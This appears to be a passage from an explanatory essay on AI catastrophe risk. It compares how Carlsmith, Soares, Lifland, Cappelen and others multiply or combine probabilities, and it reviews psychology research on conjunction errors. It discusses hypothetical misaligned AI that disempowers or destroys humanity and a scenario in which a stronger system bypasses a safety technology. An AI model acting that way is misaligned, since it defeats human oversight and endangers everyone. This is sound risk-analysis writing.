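The equivalent premise for AI is harder to find. Carlsmith suggested a sudden jump in AI capabilities or general incompetence in society, but he saw little connection between how hard the safety problem is and how soon the technology will arrive. The best link he could find between those two was the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. That possibility would make them correlated in what an observer should believe, even if neither causes the other. Someone who came to trust Yudkowsky's picture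 after seeing its first parts confirmed should raise the probability of the rest.

Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive. But he objected that Carlsmith had treated survival as the easy outcome, with many ways to reach it, while Soares thought survival required many things to go right.

### Ruin as the default

Soares set out that view in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), posted under the username So8res. People kept telling him that he seemed to think catastrophe required a narrow set of events. He thought they had it backwards, because in his model most possible futures end in ruin. He put the chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people now alive at more than 90%.

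Soares sorted what must go right into three groups, beginning with the state of the world. Some use of early artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be able to stop anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading developer must know of it and accept it. Governments must not interfere, and the developer must have enough time. Soares thought having enough time very likely meant either that only one organization could build AGI for several years, or that everyone able to build it was cautious and avoided pressuring the others.

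Technical alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, would also have to succeed. Researchers would have to notice every deadly problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they had an AGI to study. Their work would also have to shape how developers built the system.

The last group concerns the leading organization. Its managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one, even when experts disagree and everyone is in a hurry. Staff must recognize signs of danger and have enough influence to act on them. The organization must also avoid leaks and splits that would spread the technology, since a lead over competitors might give it three years to work on alignment instead of six months.

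Soares called this a toy model. He acknowledged that a very good technical solution could make up for weaknesses elsewhere. He also anticipated the objection that his list repeated the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and responded by conceding that the items were correlated. He left out deliberate misuse.

A commenter called titotal noticed that a major premise was missing. Soares's list supports a high risk of ruin only if a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, because otherwise not everything on the list is necessary for survival. Soares hadn't argued in the post that it would, and an AI could do things that people don't want without killing them all. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence was a low bar. His evidence included AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against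 itself. He accepted that this was a strong hint, not proof, that AI would do the same in science and engineering.

Eli Lifland, in a review of Carlsmith's report, made a related objection to its framing. Carlsmith asked how likely a catastrophe was, while Lifland preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely. He thought the usual framing led readers to picture one AI system or a few and forget how many developers there might be. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that disempowers humanity, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%. In practice, the risks would be less independent, because developers copy methods and learn from each other's accidents.

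Carlsmith agreed that it mattered whether humanity could reach a state where no developer would release such a system. But he thought asking about a good future in general was too broad, since misuse and dangers unrelated to AI could also prevent one. Lifland still multiplied his own figures for the six premises, which gave 30%, but he corrected for the framing by also estimating the risk from AI by all routes, which he put at roughly 35% to 40%.

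### The argument over the 80% premise

The dispute came up again in August 2025 in the comments on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, a post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about the benefits of seeking modest changes at AI companies. Yudkowsky asked how "moderates" at Open Philanthropy came to believe things that looked absurd in retrospect. One of his examples was Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which he said "involved only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI".

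Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was false. Carlsmith's 80% was the probability of strong incentives to build the specific kind of system described in his first premise, which is a narrower claim than saying someone would try to build an AI agent. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

Greenblatt would have given the premise about 90%, or perhaps 95% on reflection. He agreed that people would pay more than $50 billion for such a system, but thought that by the time anyone could build one, a different kind of AI might be more competitive. Another commenter thought even 90% was so low that he offered to bet against it. But raising this premise alone from 80% to 100% would only increase Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.4%.

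One commenter then pointed out that a correct prediction made in advance is evidence for the predictor's view of the world, but that calling the answer obvious afterwards adds no evidence. Yudkowsky's defenders thought people could still learn from an old mistake by asking what kind of thinking had produced it.

Greenblatt made his correction without defending the 5%. He said that he had considered the report importantly wrong when it came out, and that it did suffer from the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, he said, AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build the systems Carlsmith described, so takeover did not require one of the premises whose probabilities Carlsmith multiplied. Carlsmith had made only a small allowance for such cases.

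## Where the two sides part, and what evidence bears on it

Soares's list of things that must go right is open to the same objection he made to Carlsmith's premises.

### Which outcome needs many things to happen?

One pessimistic argument is that developers can notice and correct failures until AI becomes able to defeat humanity, but after that a single failure could be fatal. If two dozen things about the system and its surroundings change at that point, developers may have to prepare for all of them without a second try.

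Suppose each of the 24 preparations has a 95% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that they all work is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. If the true chance that all 24 work were 90%, a person multiplying equal estimates would need to put each one at about 99.6%, and few people would be willing to give so high a number 24 times.

The same reasoning would have ruled out computer programs that draw pictures people enjoy. Such a program has to get hands, birds and combinations of colours right, yet these programs exist, because the problems aren't independent. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who multiplies 24 separate risks. It is a weaker answer to the worry about having only one try, because the first image programs were terrible, but a bad picture does no great harm, so their developers could improve them gradually.

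Soares, posting as So8res, replied that the requirements are correlated because they depend on humanity's general competence. A world able to solve one of these problems is probably better at solving the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He said that adding problems to the list could never lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's future competence.

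Suppose, as an invented example, that humanity must meet ten requirements to survive. There is a 10% chance that it turns out to be competent about AI, in which case it has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement. Otherwise it has a 30% chance of meeting each. The average chance of meeting a single requirement is then 36.5%, and raising that to the tenth power gives 0.004%. But the actual chance of survival is about 6%, nearly all of it from the case where humanity is competent. Ten more requirements would only lower it to 3.6%.

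Soares can avoid the reversed fallacy, but his pessimism then depends mainly on how likely humanity is to become competent. He cited the American government's response to COVID-19 and the small share of AI researchers working on alignment, most of whom he thought weren't engaging with the deadly problems. This evidence supports a low estimate of that likelihood, but hardly a precise one.

According to titotal, the argument omits the premise that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity. This premise could matter even more. If people had a 50% chance of stopping such an AI after failing to meet the requirements, survival in the example would rise from 6% to 53%. Rob Bensinger replied in part that natural selection never shaped human brains for science, so engineers who aim for scientific ability should be able to do much better. That is a good reason to expect AI to surpass people at science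 eventually, but whether an early system could also overpower them depends on what it controls and how well people have prepared.

A model with the opposite structure can also produce a high risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, described four ways in which humanity could survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
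- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that want to.

Catastrophe requires all four routes to fail. Each percentage in the table is an illustrative estimate of the chance that a route works if the routes to its left have failed.

| Point of view | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
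|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. A "hesitant pessimist", who gives each route a 5% to 25% chance of success, puts the risk between about 32% and 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is 32%.) These numbers aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years instead of the period to 2070. "Destroyed" here includes a drastic fall in population or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

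Cappelen and his co-authors think the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75%, if neither plateau happens, to keep the risk down to 5%. They consider that a strong commitment, given the difficulties they raise for each. But someone who has good reasons to trust alignment can reasonably accept 75%, so the argument depends on those difficulties.

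Each route to survival also has its own requirements. A ban, for example, needs worldwide agreement, countries that resist cheating, and enough stability to last for thousands of years. Suppose a route has five independent requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met. The route then has a 33% chance of working. If it is the only route, the chance of catastrophe is 67%, but with four independent routes like it, the chance falls to 20%.

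Soares's list mostly describes the requirements of one route to survival, in which a leading developer builds an aligned AGI and uses it to protect the world. He also mentioned that people might learn to run copies of human brains on computers before they build AGI, but he was pessimistic about this. To find out whether survival requires everything on his list, one would have to ask, for each item, what would happen if it alone failed. If a ban or good oversight could still save humanity, survival doesn't require that item.

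### How correlated are the steps?

Allowing for correlation between the steps usually raises the estimated probability of the outcome that needs every step to happen. That outcome is catastrophe in Carlsmith's calculation and survival in Soares's, so correlation doesn't favour one side.

The size of the effect depends on how far apart the possible explanations are. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that Kokotajlo's six probabilities for Carlsmith's premises are right and a 50% chance that Thorstad's are. Averaging their probabilities for each premise and multiplying the averages gives about 4%. But Kokotajlo's product is 44% and Thorstad's is practically zero, so the reader's estimate should be 22%. The 4% is too low because this method gives both men equal weight at every step, even after several premises that Thorstad thought unlikely have come true.

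Now suppose that a reader thinks Carlsmith's first two premises have come true, so that people can build the systems he described and have strong incentives to do so. His other four numbers give

40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 10%

which is almost twice his original 5.1%. The reader has no automatic reason to change the remaining numbers, because Carlsmith had already assumed the first two premises when he chose them. Learning something further could justify a change. If the technology arrived decades before 2070, for instance, researchers would have had less time to make it safe. The reader might also have learned which forecasters to trust.

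Kokotajlo gave the first two premises a combined chance of 69%, and Thorstad gave them 15%. After seeing both premises come true, a reader who had thought Kokotajlo and Thorstad equally likely to be right should put the chance that Kokotajlo is right at 82%, and the reader's estimate of the risk of catastrophe rises to 52%. Almost all of the shift toward Kokotajlo comes from the premise about incentives, to which Kokotajlo gave 90% and Thorstad 20%, because they had nearly agreed about when the technology would arrive.

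Seeing the first two premises come true would give a reader almost no reason to favor Kokotajlo over the superforecasters, or the reverse. The superforecasters' medians for those premises multiply to 72%, slightly more than Kokotajlo's 69%. They disagreed with him mainly about the later premises. When an early premise comes true, it can support a pessimistic view of the later ones only if the optimists had thought it less likely than the pessimists did.

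In *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a blogger looked for shared outlooks among Carlsmith's reviewers. Of the 15 pairs of premises, 13 had positive correlations, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to do the same for the other. The blogger warned that the result deserved almost no trust as statistics. The correlations also measure how reviewers' opinions vary, which may differ from how the events are connected. A pessimistic reviewer might give all six premises higher probabilities even if the events were independent.

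The post makes a better case with an investing example. Someone who has bet against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer and lost each time should hesitate before doing it again with Boeing, even if the reason for the new bet is unrelated. Similarly, someone who has repeatedly been wrong where an opponent was right should start to trust the opponent, even without understanding why the opponent did better. The post adds a theorem that idealized reasoners become almost certain of a simple source's next prediction after enough correct ones. However, that result concerns an unlimited run of predictions, whereas Carlsmith had six premises.

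Steps can also work against each other. Cappelen and his co-authors imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system that could destroy a small city. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system bypasses the technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been lost, people might have banned the research in time. In this scenario better oversight makes a ban less likely, so treating the two as independent would make humanity look safer than it is. The philosophers wanted safety researchers to work on turning accidents into bans, though they didn't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

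Evidence about smaller failures could help settle how closely the later steps are linked. If developers repeatedly fix problems only after harm has occurred, they seem less likely to prevent the next one. A long record of preventing problems when little is at stake would give more reason to expect them to do the same when the stakes are high. Neither record would be conclusive, because an AI system strong enough to defeat people might fail in new ways.

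### Which way do people err?

The experiment about Poland did not show whether people had overrated the story or underrated the outcome on its own. Tversky and Kahneman warned that when people think in scenarios, they tend to judge an outcome reached by a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, as more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan.

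Experiments with known probabilities can show which way people err. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between two bets. The first was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. The second was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back after each draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although it had a 48% chance of winning and the first had a 50% chance. Most also preferred the first bet to one on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which had a 52% chance.

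People seem to start from the probability of a single event and adjust too little, so they overrate conjunctions and underrate disjunctions. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rated "A or B" as less likely than one of the two events. The participants hadn't misread "or" as excluding the case where both happen, and their answers looked more like averages of the two events' likelihoods.

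Experience doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave people more experience of the separate events. The participants' estimates for conjunctions then followed the true probabilities more closely, but were still too high.

Both sides can use these results, because people tend to overestimate the probability of an outcome that requires many steps. That outcome could be catastrophe, or it could be survival, which people will be too hopeful about because each safeguard looks likely to work. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about which outcome requires many steps, and therefore about the direction of the bias.

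The gambles don't refute Yudkowsky's complaint about multiplying. The people in Bar-Hillel's experiment knew the probability of each draw but combined them incorrectly, an error a calculator would have fixed. Yudkowsky was worried that people choose the wrong probabilities to multiply. The same person could overestimate the probability of a chain of events when judging it as a whole, and underestimate it when estimating each step separately.

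### What people leave off a list

A different error affects the routes that nobody lists. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a study of "fault trees", diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. They showed car mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start, including faults in the ignition and fuel systems, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics estimated how many of 100 hypothetical cases belonged to each branch.

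Another group of mechanics saw a tree with three major branches missing. They should have moved all the cases from those branches to "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half as much as it should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject made this error less, but still didn't adjust completely.

Carlsmith's small allowance for catastrophes outside his six premises resembles the fault tree's "all other problems" category, and the fault-tree results are a reason to suspect that it was too small. Cappelen and his co-authors acknowledged that they left out other routes to survival. If some unlisted route had a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed, their moderate optimist's estimate of the risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

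In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but generally seems more probable. Naming the particular ways something could happen is called unpacking. Their experiments supported the prediction that unpacking an outcome raises its judged probability and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

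By this theory, a long list of ways for AI to kill everyone should make catastrophe seem more likely, and a list of survival stories should make it seem less likely. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the list may remind people of possibilities they had wrongly ignored. The experiments show that judgments depend on how an event is described, but we would need to know how often the event happens to tell which description leads to better judgments.

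People can also make the opposite error to the multiple-stage fallacy by adding up many small overestimates. Suppose there are 20 routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, and no two can happen together. The total chance is 20%, but someone who gives each route 3%, which still sounds modest, gets 60%.

### Does splitting a question make forecasts better?

Tversky and Kahneman thought that splitting a question into parts and calculating the answer gives "some protection" against conjunction errors. In the version of their heart-attack survey that asked for percentages, the error rate fell from 65% to 31% when people first had to estimate the percentage of men over 55. Their answers became much more consistent, but consistent answers can still be far from the truth.

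There is less evidence on whether multiplying stages gives accurate answers. *Multiple stages of fallacy* says the answers are too low, but its author had seen no good evidence for the common claim that experience proves this. It also says that critics worry too much about alternative routes and too little about correlation, because most AI takeovers would probably satisfy most of Carlsmith's premises.

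A fair test would use several hundred questions that will have clear answers within a year or two. Researchers would randomly assign forecasters to estimate each outcome's probability directly, in three steps, or in ten steps. Every outcome would have to require all the steps, and the steps would share a cause in some questions but not in others. If the ten-step forecasts were consistently lower than the direct ones, and the events happened more often than the ten-step forecasts implied, that would support Yudkowsky's view.
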